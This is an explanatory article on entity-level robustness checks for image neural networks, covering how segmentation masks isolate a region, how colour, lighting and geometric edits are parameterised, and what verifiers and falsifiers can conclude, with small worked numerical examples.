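# Entity-level image edits for checking neural network robustness: how to isolate a region, define its changes and test or verify the network

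## What an entity-level robustness check asks

An entity-level robustness check tests whether an image-processing neural network's output changes when one thing in a picture is changed and every other pixel stays the same. For example, most people would say that a classifier that labels photographs of faces as male or female shouldn't change its label when only the hair colour changes. The check states that expectation precisely enough for software to refute it or, sometimes, prove it. The hair is the *entity*, a thing in the image that a person would name. The pixels that show it form the *region*, R, and the unedited photograph is the *seed image*, x₀.

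Entity-level robustness checking is part of neural network verification, a field that draws on decades of work on proving ordinary programs correct. A programmer can write down what a factorial function should compute, but as Albarghouthi (2021) explains in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Researchers therefore check narrower properties that a good network should have. They most often study robustness, which means that small changes to the input should not change the output. The case for entity-level checks is largely about which changes should count.

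### The correctness problem

A network takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 values, with three per pixel. A network with n inputs and m outputs is a function N from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ. A classifier outputs a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. A driving network might have a single output, the steering angle.

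Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, define a correctness problem as a pair: a network and a property. The property has a *precondition*, which says which inputs are under consideration, and a *postcondition*, which says what the outputs must then satisfy. The claim to check is

for all x in ℝⁿ: precondition(x) → postcondition(N(x))

The arrow means "if … then", so an image that fails the precondition cannot make the claim false. In the hair example, x meets the precondition if it is the seed image with the hair recoloured in some permitted way, and the postcondition is that N gives x the same label as x₀. A single image that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition is a *counterexample* and disproves the claim. The property does not require the original label to be right, so a classifier passes if it mislabels the seed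 image and repeats the mistake for every permitted hair colour.

Suppose a seed image has four grey pixels, x₀ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7), and the first two show hair. The network computes a score of x₃ + x₄ for class A and 2(x₁ + x₂) for class B, so the seed image scores 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B and is labelled A. Lightening both hair pixels by t leaves the score for A at 1.5 but raises the score for B to 1 + 4t, so the label changes to B once t passes 0.125. The property therefore holds if the precondition allows t to run from 0 to 0.1, but fails if it allows t up to 0.4, where t = 0.2 is a counterexample.

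### What verifiers, falsifiers and tests can conclude

An ordinary test runs the network on chosen images. If t can go up to 0.4 and a tester finds no violation at 0.05 or 0.1, the test has checked only those two images. A *falsifier* searches for a counterexample, usually by following the gradient, the direction in which the scores change fastest. In the toy case, it would increase t until the label flipped. A counterexample proves that the network violates the postcondition, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the postcondition holds, because the search may have missed a violation. A *verifier* tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every permitted input, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

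That extra power comes with restrictions. Toledo and colleagues note that verifiers often handle only a small set of activation functions (the non-linear steps inside a network) and falsifiers need functions they can differentiate, while testing works with practically anything.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. Soundness matters more for safety, since an unsound tool can certify a network that fails. Completeness alone is worth very little. Szász and colleagues observe that a plain search for counterexamples becomes a complete method if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. It then reports every true property as true, because a true property has no counterexamples, but it also reports many false properties as true.

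Many sound verifiers are incomplete because they work with approximations. *Bound propagation*, for instance, computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each layer's values from limits on the input. Albarghouthi gives an example with two classes in which the limits are 0.1 to 0.2 for the first score and 0.15 to 0.4 for the second. The ranges overlap, so a sound tool cannot conclude that the second class always scores higher and has to return "unknown". The second class may still always score higher, because the limits can be looser than the values the network actually produces.

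Real tools do not always meet these definitions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which a correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to prove it with a counterexample, which the organisers ran through the network themselves. A result of "holds" comes with no evidence that is as easy to check, and the organisers name machine-produced proofs as a long-term goal. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample, so a soundness theorem about an algorithm does not rule out bugs in the program.

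Results from the same contest give a rough idea of how much harder proving is than searching. One entry, SuperSimple, is a minimal baseline that runs a standard gradient search, then tries basic bound propagation, followed by an optimised version. On the main track it found violations in 1,007 cases, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982. Some of that large gap in proofs probably reflects the networks SuperSimple couldn't handle at all (the tables credit it with 17 benchmarks and the winner with 24).

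Even a correct proof usually treats the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. A network running in a car or a phone rounds its numbers, and the rounding depends on the precision and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that such details trigger, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They designed those networks to deceive, so the result is weak evidence of how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an honestly trained network.

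### The norm ball

Most robustness work on images uses the same precondition. Pick a distance ε and consider every image within ε of the seed image:

{ x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε }

This set is a *norm ball*. The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change in any single pixel value, so each value can change by up to ε independently of the others. Another choice is the ℓ₂ norm, the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values, which allows large changes to a few values or small changes to many.

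The radii are small. In the 2026 competition, a benchmark of small vision transformers (a network design that cuts an image into square tiles) uses ε = 1/255, which is one step on the 256-level brightness scale in an ordinary image file. Another benchmark goes up to 8/255. Changing hair from dark brown to blond shifts its pixel values by roughly a hundred steps, so a proof at these radii does not cover that change.

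Making the ℓ∞ ball bigger doesn't help. Albarghouthi compares a handwritten 7 with a copy that has one small white dot on its black background. The dot changes a pixel from 0 to 1, so the smallest ball around the original that contains the copy has radius 1, and that ball also contains the all-black and all-white images. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large, because a uniform mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every image, and no classifier should be expected to keep its label over a ball that includes it.

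In the four-pixel example, robustness within a norm ball does not imply robustness to lightening the hair, or the reverse. With ε = 0.05, the label stays A throughout the ball because B is at most 1.2 and A is at least 1.4, yet lightening the hair by 0.2 flips the label. With ε = 0.1, the ball contains a violation, (0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6), but lightening the hair by up to 0.1 never changes the label, because the violation also requires the two pixels outside the hair to darken. A norm-ball proof establishes robustness to an entity edit only when the ball is large enough to contain every edited image, which is rarely possible for visible changes of colour.

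### The case for checking entities

Toledo and colleagues based their 2023 argument on this mismatch. They grant that pixel-level properties over the whole image are useful because people can state them easily, apply them to any dataset, and use them to check resistance to sensor noise, lighting changes and deliberate attacks. But they argue that such properties miss failures tied to a particular thing in the scene.

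The paper's first example is vehicle colour. It cites news reports of fatal Tesla Autopilot crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, and connects them with a light-coloured truck and a shaded road barrier. It argues that engineers would have been more likely to expose the fault before deployment if they could have specified that the steering angle should stay the same whatever the colour of the vehicle ahead. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test a driving network, and crashes can have causes other than a network's sensitivity to colour.

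The skin-colour examples vary in how well they fit an entity-level check. In the best one, a Google image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned arm holding a thermometer and "electronic device" to one of a light-skinned arm holding the same thermometer. One region differs, the object stays the same, and the label changes, which is the pattern an entity-level check is meant to find. In another example, Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas, but a skin-colour edit might or might not have changed that label. The last example, the COMPAS software that American courts use to predict reoffending, doesn't fit because it works from questionnaire answers and criminal records, not images.

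Toledo and colleagues point to two earlier entity-level methods, PhysGAN and DeepBillboard, both from 2020, which tested driving networks and concentrated on signs. They criticize this line of work because a person had to find the entity by hand, which is slow and error-prone, and because the methods covered few types of entity and either stayed within one domain or didn't extend to other kinds of change. They cite a figure of 5,400 seconds, an hour and a half, to segment one image by hand, and estimate about 500 person-days for the 8,417 face photographs in their own study. That estimate assumes 24-hour days; at eight hours a day it would be about 1,600. However, the hour and a half comes from a paper on labelling whole scenes in computer games, and outlining one head of hair surely takes less. Even so, segmenting that many photographs by hand would be impractical, and their software generated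 the properties for all of them in under 30 minutes.

They described the field in 2023 as relying mostly on pixel constraints over the whole input, and that remains broadly right. Many of the image benchmarks in the 2026 competition still use norm balls. Among the exceptions, one benchmark uses a generative model to produce sheared handwritten digits, and another covers tiny camera movements in indoor scenes. The team behind the sheared digits says that such real-world shifts get less study than norm-bounded changes. Neither benchmark changes a single object in the picture while holding the rest fixed.

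### Identification, transformation, encoding

Toledo and colleagues propose a framework that starts from a seed image and produces a correctness problem that existing tools can take. In the identification step, a segmentation model, which is a network that assigns pixels to types of entity or to individual entities, picks out the region R automatically. In the transformation step, a function with adjustable parameters edits the region and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The images it can produce with the permitted parameter values form the *input set*. For a face, the permitted values might be a range of human skin tones. The encoding step combines the input set with a postcondition chosen by the user and writes both in a form that verifiers, falsifiers and testing tools accept. Toledo and colleagues do this with a *prefix network*, extra layers in front of the tested network that turn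 a colour and an intensity into an edited image. The tool then searches over a handful of colour settings, whereas with a norm ball it would search over every pixel.

The entity-level approach is a proposal with a small feasibility study. Toledo and colleagues presented the five-page paper in December 2023 at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, in the "Ideas, Visions and Reflections" track. Its examples of desirable properties include a label that stays the same when a car's model changes, straight hair becomes curly, or a pedestrian stands elsewhere on the pavement. The feasibility study is much narrower, covering only colour changes to faces and hair for one gender classifier. Falsifiers found violations for between 5 and 6 per cent of the photographs. The study did not use a verifier, so it provides no evidence about whether the remaining photographs could be proved safe.

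## Finding the region: segmentation and its errors

An entity-level check edits only the pixels in R, so its result applies only to changes in those pixels. If R is meant to be the hair but includes part of the forehead, the result applies to changes in both. Toledo and colleagues accept any segmentation model that is accurate enough and whose output can be converted into a set of pixels.

### From scores to a set of pixels

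A *semantic* segmentation model scores each pixel for every entity type and assigns it to the highest-scoring type, so all the cars in a street form a single region. An *instance* segmentation model gives each car its own mask. Testing whether the steering angle depends on the colour of the car ahead requires an instance mask, because editing the whole type would recolour every car in view. Toledo and colleagues allow for both, with one pixel set per entity type and a numbered subset for each individual.

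Instance models often classify each pixel separately. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) describes this calculation for SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta. Each pixel gets a score a, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns into a probability, and the pixel belongs to R if that probability is above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, a pixel with a = 0.4 (probability 0.60) belongs to R and its neighbour with a = −0.4 (probability 0.40) doesn't. The mask contains only ones and zeros, so the edit treats the first pixel as certainly hair and the second as certainly background.

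A separate threshold applies to whole objects. Detectron2, one of the two models in the 2023 study, can be set to keep only objects whose label confidence exceeds a chosen value, such as 0.75 or 0.9. In SAM 3, the confidence is the product of two scores, one for whether the named thing is in the image at all and one for whether this object matches the name. An object with a match score of 0.9 in an image with a presence score of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72, so it passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.75.

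Raising the confidence threshold removes wrong objects but also loses real ones, some classes more than others. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports that SAM 3 is least confident about small classes, including pedestrians, traffic cones and bicycles. A strict threshold would therefore tend to drop entities that a driving check should cover. The paper's pipeline keeps low-scoring masks and uses depth measurements to discard those that match nothing real, but an ordinary photograph has no depth measurements. High confidence also doesn't guarantee a good outline, since a model can be almost certain that an object is a car and still leave its wing mirrors out of the mask.

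### General and specialised models

The 2023 prototype combined a general segmentation model with a specialised one. The general model, Detectron2, was trained on the LVIS collection of labelled photographs and recognises over 1,200 entity types, including cars, signs, fruit and appliances. The specialised model, a MobileNetV2 U-Net trained on headshots, labels each pixel as face, hair or background, and presumably supplied the masks for the face and hair properties. Toledo and colleagues point to individual counterexamples in which the mask looks right, but they don't measure mask accuracy on their 8,417 photographs, so readers can't tell how many of the regions were wrong.

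Twelve hundred types is still a fixed list, whereas newer models take the entity's name as text. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) traces the change from detectors such as Grounding DINO and OWLv2, which output boxes, to YOLOE (2025) and SAM 3, which output masks directly. A box can't serve as R because it includes the background around the object, so users of the older detectors had to pass each box to a second model to get a mask. The earlier SAM 2 needed a point, box or rough mask for each object, as *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains. *DGSeg* (2026) adds that such segmenters are sensitive to poor prompts, so a badly placed box can produce a bad mask.

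*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every match. It takes 30 milliseconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, so all 8,417 face photographs would take about four minutes. On LVIS, without training on that dataset, it scores 48.5 for average precision, a measure out of 100 that penalises missed objects, false detections and badly fitting masks. The best earlier model tested that way scored 38.5.

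On the paper's own benchmark, which covers a far larger vocabulary, SAM 3 scores 54.1 and human annotators score 72.8. The score is the product of how well the model judges whether the thing is present and how well its masks match when it is. A face photograph contains a face, so mask matching is the relevant measure for the 2023 study. On that measure the gap is narrower, at about 66 for SAM 3 and 77 for people. People score well below 100 because they disagree about where things end. Carion and colleagues give the example of whether a "mirror" includes its frame. Similarly, anyone checking hair has to decide whether it includes beards and eyebrows before judging whether a model's mask is correct.

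*Intersection over union* (IoU) comes closer than either score to describing the outline directly. It is the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the total area they cover. When a user clicks on the object to guide the model, SAM 3's average IoU across 37 datasets is 66.1 per cent after one click, 81.3 after three and 85.1 after five. At an IoU of 85 per cent, a mask wholly inside the true region misses 15 per cent of it, while one that wholly encloses the region spills over by nearly 18 per cent of the region's area. Tidy hair against a plain wall may be easier to segment than the many kinds of image in these datasets, but the averages give no reason to treat an automatic mask as exact.

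### What labelling by hand would cost

People can draw the masks instead. Toledo and colleagues assume this takes 5,400 seconds per image, so their 8,417 photographs would take about 12,600 hours, or almost 1,600 eight-hour days.

The 5,400-second figure comes from a table in *Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016). It is the time needed to label a whole street photograph from the Cityscapes dataset finely, with 97 per cent of the pixels assigned to classes at 349 pixels a second. Coarse labelling of the same kind of scene took 420 seconds.

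The SAM 3 paper gives a better guide to how long one entity takes to label. Carion and colleagues timed people drawing masks from scratch for every match to a given phrase in a food or drink photograph, and the average was 90 seconds. At that rate, masking hair in 8,417 photographs would take about 210 hours, or 26 working days, and masking faces would take the same again. Hair may take longer, because most portraits contain it, while the average includes phrases that match nothing in the picture. The time fell to 23 seconds when a model proposed masks, other models checked them and people corrected the failures, which would mean about seven working days per entity type.

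Automatic segmentation takes under 30 minutes and is still far faster, though by a much smaller factor than the 2023 estimate suggests. The lower figure also makes it practical to have a model draw all the masks and people correct those that an important result depends on.

### What each kind of mask error does

Toledo and colleagues observe that segmentation errors produce false positives in testing and false guarantees in verification. The effect also depends on the kind of error.

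| Error | Effect on a falsifier's result | Effect on a verifier's result |
|---|---|---|
| Entity missed | No violation can turn up | No proof, or an empty one |
| Wrong entity | A violation concerns the colour of something else | A proof concerns something else |
| Mask too small | A violation may need a half-recoloured entity; real violations can stay hidden | A proof leaves out part of the entity |
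| Mask too large | A violation may depend on changed background | A proof may or may not carry over to the true region |
| Hard edge through hair | The network may be reacting to a fringe of the wrong colour | A proof covers images with the fringe, and perhaps no natural ones |

A missed entity is harmless if the software skips the image and records that it did. But if the software passes on an empty mask, the edit changes nothing and the input set contains only the seed image. A verifier then correctly but trivially proves that the network's label stays the same across the set. Counting such cases as successes would inflate the proportion of images proved safe.

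Wrong-entity errors are common enough that Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 to avoid them. They used "hard negatives", phrases that name nothing in the picture but for which an earlier version of the model still drew masks. Training a reduced version of SAM 3 with 30 such phrases per image raised its score for judging whether the named entity was present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

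The mask's hard edge causes errors even when the annotator is careful, because many pixels at the edge of a head of hair show both hair and background. Suppose a pixel is 40 per cent hair, with a brightness of 0.2, and 60 per cent wall, with a brightness of 0.9, so its overall brightness is 0.62. If the hair is lightened to 0.6, the pixel should become 0.78. A mask value of 0 leaves it at 0.62, which is too dark, and a mask value of 1 adds the full 0.4 and raises it to the maximum of 1, which is too bright. These errors form a halo along the outline of the head. A falsifier searches for edits that change the network's scores, so if the network is sensitive to halos, the search will exploit them.

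A person can spot a mask error in a counterexample image, where it may appear as a halo or a tinted forehead. A proof produces no image to inspect, so anyone who relies on it has to examine the mask itself.

### When a generous mask is safe

One precaution is to draw the mask slightly too large, to make sure it contains the whole entity. Whether this works depends on which pixel changes are allowed.

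Suppose first that each pixel in the region may vary independently by up to ε. Let T be the true region, R a larger mask that contains it, and S(T) and S(R) the corresponding input sets. An image in S(T) differs from the original only in T, by at most ε per pixel. It is also in S(R), because S(R) allows the extra pixels to stay unchanged. A proof that the network is robust on S(R) therefore also holds for S(T). However, S(R) is harder to prove safe, and it may contain violations that occur only when the extra pixels change.

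A counterexample, by contrast, also holds for the true region if it was found with a mask that lies wholly inside that region. Someone unsure of the outline can therefore use two masks, an outer one for proofs and an inner one for finding counterexamples. If the proof fails on the outer mask and the search finds nothing on the inner one, it remains unknown whether the network is robust to changes in the true region.

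None of this holds when the edit recolours the region as a whole, as in the 2023 study. In the earlier four-pixel example, where class A scores x₃ + x₄ and class B scores 2(x₁ + x₂), lightening the two hair pixels by t changes the label once t passes 0.125. If the mask includes the third pixel by mistake, the score for A becomes 1.5 + t while the score for B is still 1 + 4t, so the label changes only when t passes 0.167. If the property allows t up to 0.15, a verifier proves it for the larger mask even though it is false for the real hair. The proof misses the failure because the larger mask's input set requires the third pixel to change too, and so excludes images in which only the hair is lightened.

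The repair is to stop forcing the uncertain pixels to change in full. Choose a core that is certainly hair and a band around it that contains the doubtful pixels. If pixel i has value x₀ᵢ in the seed image and would have value cᵢ when fully recoloured, let its new value be

xᵢ = (1 − wᵢ) x₀ᵢ + wᵢ cᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 1 in the core and 0 beyond the band, and each band pixel has its own weight, which can take any value from 0 to 1. If the true outline lies within the band, the input set now contains the correctly recoloured image, given by weights of 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The set also contains soft edges. For example, a weight of 0.4 gives the earlier half-hair, half-wall pixel its correct value of 0.78. In the four-pixel image, treating the third pixel as part of the band changes the score for A to 1.5 + w₃t. Because the verifier has to allow for w₃ = 0, it correctly reports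 that the property fails once t exceeds 0.125.

If each pixel in the band has its own independent weight, an outline 600 pixels long with a band five pixels wide adds 3,000 weights to a handful of colour settings. That is far fewer than the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph, but each weight multiplies a colour change, which makes a proof harder. Independent weights also allow speckled edges that no camera would record, so a falsifier may return a violation that depends on the speckle. Requiring neighbouring weights to have similar values would reduce this problem, but the set might then exclude some possible sharp outlines.

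One way to place the band is to use the segmentation model's pixel probabilities, for instance by putting pixels above 0.95 in the core and those between 0.05 and 0.95 in the band. This is a heuristic, because the model can be wrong about a pixel even when its probability is close to 0 or 1. A band of reasonable width also doesn't help if the model has masked the wrong object, such as a hat.

### Certificates for segmentation networks

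A segmentation model is a neural network, so small changes to its input can alter its masks. Researchers have tried to prove limits on how much the masks can change. *Benchmark* (Pal, Lee and Johnson, 2023) offers verification problems for networks that segment handwritten digits in images no larger than 64 by 84 pixels, under an attack that darkens bright pixels by one step out of 255. In 2025, two groups reported methods for full-size photographs.

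*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) builds networks whose outputs can move at most L times as far as their inputs. If the best class at a pixel leads the runner-up by a margin M, no change to the image with an ℓ₂ size below M/(√2 L), the pixel's radius, can alter that pixel's label. To bound how many labels a change of ℓ₂ size ε can alter across the image, the method counts how many squared radii it can add, smallest first, before the total would exceed ε². With radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, at most two of the three pixels can change label.

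On Cityscapes, the method guarantees that at least 81.8 per cent of pixels stay correct for ε = 0.1, in about a tenth of a second per image. An older method that runs the network on many noisy copies of the image reached 83.1 per cent, but it took about a minute and its guarantee is only probabilistic. However, an ε of 0.1 is tiny. Spread evenly over the three million or so values of such an image, it changes each one by about a seventieth of a brightness step. Guarantees for small classes can also be much weaker than the average. For "person", the IoU falls from 47.4 per cent on clean images to a guaranteed 3.8 per cent at ε = 0.1. The constraint on the network also lowers accuracy. Even a version trained for maximum accuracy had a mean IoU of 51.8 per cent, against 64.6 per cent for the same design without the constraint.

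Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use sampling and leave the network unchanged. Their main method runs the network on 4,000 randomly perturbed versions of an image, builds a shape around the outputs, and uses 8,000 more versions to measure how far outputs lie from that shape. This gives ranges for the outputs, which the method uses to mark each pixel as robust, non-robust or unknown. With 99.7 per cent confidence, the ranges hold for at least 99.9 per cent of perturbed images drawn in the same way. Average running times were between 5.6 and 18.3 minutes on networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. The guarantee concerns random draws, so a deliberately chosen perturbation can fall outside it.

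Neither kind of certificate would solve the main problem with an entity-level check, which is that R may be wrong. The check segments the seed image once, before any edit, and then holds R fixed. The certificates limit how far the mask could move if the image were slightly different, but a model that always includes the forehead in the hair can be perfectly stable. Certified pixel accuracy does refer to the correct labels, but computing it requires a hand-made mask, which could itself be used as R.

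Certificates could help with the band. The model's decision is fragile at pixels with a small certified radius or the status "unknown", and many of these pixels probably lie along outlines. Massena and colleagues define a version of their certificate that needs no correct labels, which would suit this use. But their method excludes networks built on standard attention layers, and SAM 3 is a transformer, so a tester would have to use a less capable segmenter to get the certificate. The sampling method works with any architecture. Certificates would matter more if the system under test ran its own segmentation on every edited image, because the mask could then change along with the colour.

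## Defining how the region may change: colour, light and position

After isolating the entity with a mask, a tester must decide which edits to permit. The most direct edits modify pixel values to recolour the entity, change the light on it or move it.

### Recolouring an entity

Toledo and colleagues define the input set for a colour change as

{ color(x₀, R, δ) : δ in Δ }

The function *color* mixes one target colour into every pixel of R and leaves the rest of x₀ alone. Its settings are δ = (C, M, Y, K, A), which stand for four amounts of printer's ink (cyan, magenta, yellow and black) and an intensity A. Δ is the set of permitted settings. The paper describes the mixing in words, and the simplest formula that fits is

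xᵢ = (1 − A) x₀ᵢ + A t, for i in R

where t is the target colour. At A = 0 the entity keeps its own colour, and at A = 1 every pixel in it equals t. A colour photograph needs the formula three times, for red, green and blue. In the usual conversion from ink, the red part of t is (1 − C)(1 − K), the green part is (1 − M)(1 − K) and the blue part is (1 − Y)(1 − K). Four inks therefore describe only three numbers, and different settings can give the same colour. Half of each coloured ink with no black, for instance, gives the same mid-grey as half black alone.

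All the pixels in the region share the same settings, so the entity changes colour as a whole. For example, suppose the first two pixels of a four-pixel grey image, x₀ = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), form the region. Pixel 1 becomes 0.2(1 − A) + At, where A ranges from 0 to 0.5 and t from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With A = 0.5, pixel 1 is darkest, at 0.1, when t = 0 and brightest, at 0.6, when t = 1. The same settings change pixel 2 to 0.2 and 0.7. Pixels 3 and 4 stay at 0.6 and 0.8.

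The two edited pixels cannot move freely within those ranges. Subtracting one from the other cancels t and leaves

x₂ − x₁ = 0.2(1 − A)

which lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so pixel 2 always stays the brighter of the two. A tester who recorded only the separate ranges would get a box that contains (0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8), where pixel 1 is brighter by 0.4. No permitted recolouring produces that image. On a graph with pixel 1 on one axis and pixel 2 on the other, the true set is a triangle with corners at (0.2, 0.4), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.7). Its area is 0.025, a tenth of the box's 0.25.

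Suppose a network changes its label whenever pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2. The network is robust to every permitted recolouring, but a verifier that starts from the box cannot prove this, because the box also contains images where pixel 1 is brighter. The box's excess over the permitted recolourings is much larger for real regions, which have thousands of pixels but still only a handful of colour settings.

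The triangle has straight edges because the formula can be made linear. It multiplies A by t, but writing s for the product At gives xᵢ = x₀ᵢ − A x₀ᵢ + s, which is linear in A and s. The limits on t become 0 ≤ s ≤ A, which are also linear. Verifiers handle linear constraints most easily. The conversion from ink to colour does not have this linear form, so a tester who wants a proof may do better to specify red, green and blue directly.

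### What the permitted colours assume

Toledo and colleagues chose a different Δ for each of their two entities. For hair they left all four inks free, reasoning that hair can be any colour. One of their counterexamples has a green tint, which is unusual but possible, since people dye their hair.

For faces, they restricted the inks to estimated skin tones taken from a palette on the colour-scheme website Scheme Color. That palette is a convenient estimate rather than a survey of human skin, so it may leave out real complexions. If each ink can vary separately within the palette's range, the set can also include colours that are not skin tones. For example, a palette that runs from a light tone with inks (0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.05) to a dark one with inks (0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.65) would also allow (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.05), which is a strong pink. Restricting t to the straight line between two neighbouring tones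 would avoid this and need only one parameter.

Recolouring a face also relies on the assumption that its colour can change independently. The study's headshot segmenter has no separate label for eyes or lips, so they probably lie inside the face mask and take on the tint. The neck and hands keep their old colour if the mask leaves them out. If the network's answer changes, it might be reacting to the mismatch between face and neck, which is a different fault from sensitivity to skin colour.

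For both entities, Toledo and colleagues capped A so that the region would not become a solid colour. The formula multiplies the difference between any two pixels in the region by 1 − A, so with A = 0.5, strands of hair keep half their contrast.

The cap also limits which colours the entity can reach, depending on the seed image. If A is at most 0.5, a pixel of black hair at 0.1 can rise only to 0.55, and a pixel of blond hair at 0.8 can fall only to 0.4, so neither person can take on the other's hair colour. The paper gives no value for its cap, but any cap that keeps much texture will have this effect. A proof over such a set would show that the network is robust to a strong tint, which is a weaker property than "gender is independent of hair colour".

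Blending only roughly models dye or paint. A strand that looks half as bright as its neighbour because it lies in shade should still look about half as bright after dyeing. Mixing in white at A = 0.5 turns values of 0.2 and 0.4 into 0.6 and 0.7, which looks more like haze than new hair. Multiplying both values by 1.5 gives 0.3 and 0.6, which keeps the ratio. But near-black hair has so little recorded detail that a large multiplier mostly amplifies camera noise.

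### Noise and light inside the mask

A tester can instead confine a norm ball to the mask, which suits camera noise or specks of dirt on one object. This masked ball covers recolouring no better than a whole-image ball does. In the four-pixel image, ε must be 0.4 to include every permitted recolouring, because pixel 1 can rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The set then also includes images that are not permitted recolourings, such as one with pixel 1 at 0.6 and pixel 2 at 0.

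In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) report distances for changes to a whole image of a handwritten digit. A brightened copy was at a distance of 17.16 from the original. A copy covered in random noise was closer, at 16.02, although only the brightened copy should clearly keep its label.

Their alternative was to put limits on the lighting change itself. Applied to a region, it reads

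xᵢ = μ x₀ᵢ + ν, for i in R

The factor μ changes the contrast, and ν makes the region lighter or darker. Since the seed image is fixed, each new pixel value is linear in μ and ν. The recolouring formula for a grey image is a special case, with μ = 1 − A and ν = At. Recolouring can therefore only reduce contrast, whereas a lighting edit with μ above 1 increases it. This can push values outside the permitted range, so the edit must clip them. For example, multiplying a pixel value of 0.8 by 1.5 gives 1.2, which is clipped to 1.

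A lighting edit confined to one region is a fair model of a bridge's shadow across a lorry or a lamp shining on a face, although it ignores that the lorry's shadowed side may reflect less light onto the road beside it. To model changing weather, the edit should cover the whole image, because the road brightens along with the car when the sun comes out.

### Moving, rotating and resizing

Geometric edits change where a pixel value appears. The standard method works backwards. For each position (x, y) in the new image, it calculates which point of the seed image should supply the value. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, list the formulas, with coordinates measured from the centre of the edit:

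| Edit | Point of the seed image that supplies (x, y) |
|---|---|
| Shift by (v₁, v₂) | (x − v₁, y − v₂) |
| Enlarge by a factor λ | (x/λ, y/λ) |
| Rotate by an angle θ | (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ) |
| Shear by m | (x − my, y) |

The point usually falls between pixels, so *bilinear interpolation* takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, with more weight on the closer ones. Along a row, the value at a point a quarter of the way from one pixel to the next is three quarters of the first pixel's value plus one quarter of the second's.

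This makes a pixel's value a complicated function of the parameters, even for a plain shift. If a row with values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 slides right by v pixels, the value at the third position rises steadily from 0.3 at v = 0 to 0.9 at v = 1, as the bright pixel arrives, and then falls to 0.1 at v = 2. Its graph has a sharp corner at v = 1. Under a rotation, the graph also curves between corners, because the value depends on sines and cosines and on interpolation in two directions.

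The formulas for a change in perspective also include a division. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) derive them for a flat object, such as a traffic sign, seen by a camera that turns or moves. In their example, one pixel goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns through 10 degrees.

### Bounds that contain the curve

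A verifier needs a simpler shape that is certain to contain this curve. The crudest choice is an interval, which in the three-pixel row would record only that the value at the third position stays between 0.1 and 0.9. A pair of straight lines, one above the curve and one below, keeps some of the link between the pixel's value and v. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses bounds made of several straight pieces.

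For this row, the interval encloses an area of 1.6 on the graph of value against v, and the best pair of single lines encloses 1.4. An upper bound that takes the smaller of two lines, 0.3 + 0.6v and 1.7 − 0.8v, follows the curve exactly and reduces the area to 0.7. More pieces would not help here, because the enclosed shape must be convex (have no dents) and the lower bound therefore cannot bend upwards under the peak. Batten and colleagues likewise find that their bounds improve most on curves with a single sharp corner and less on curves that rise and fall repeatedly.

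Checking a bound at every value of v is impossible, so the method samples some values, fits the tightest lines that hold at those values, and then works out how wrong the lines could be in between. Suppose it samples the row at v = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, where the third position has values of 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The tightest single upper line is 0.65 − 0.1v. This line falls below the peak at v = 1, where it gives 0.55 but the true value is 0.9.

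The correction relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a function can change. The gap between the curve and the line changes by at most 0.7 for each unit of v. It is zero at the samples, v = 0.5 and v = 1.5, and no point between them is more than 0.5 from a sample. The curve can therefore exceed the line by at most 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Raising the line by 0.35 gives 1 − 0.1v, which the curve never exceeds and, in this case, just touches at its peak. On real images the calculated limit is usually higher than the true one, so the method cuts the range into smaller intervals until the possible error falls below a chosen tolerance.

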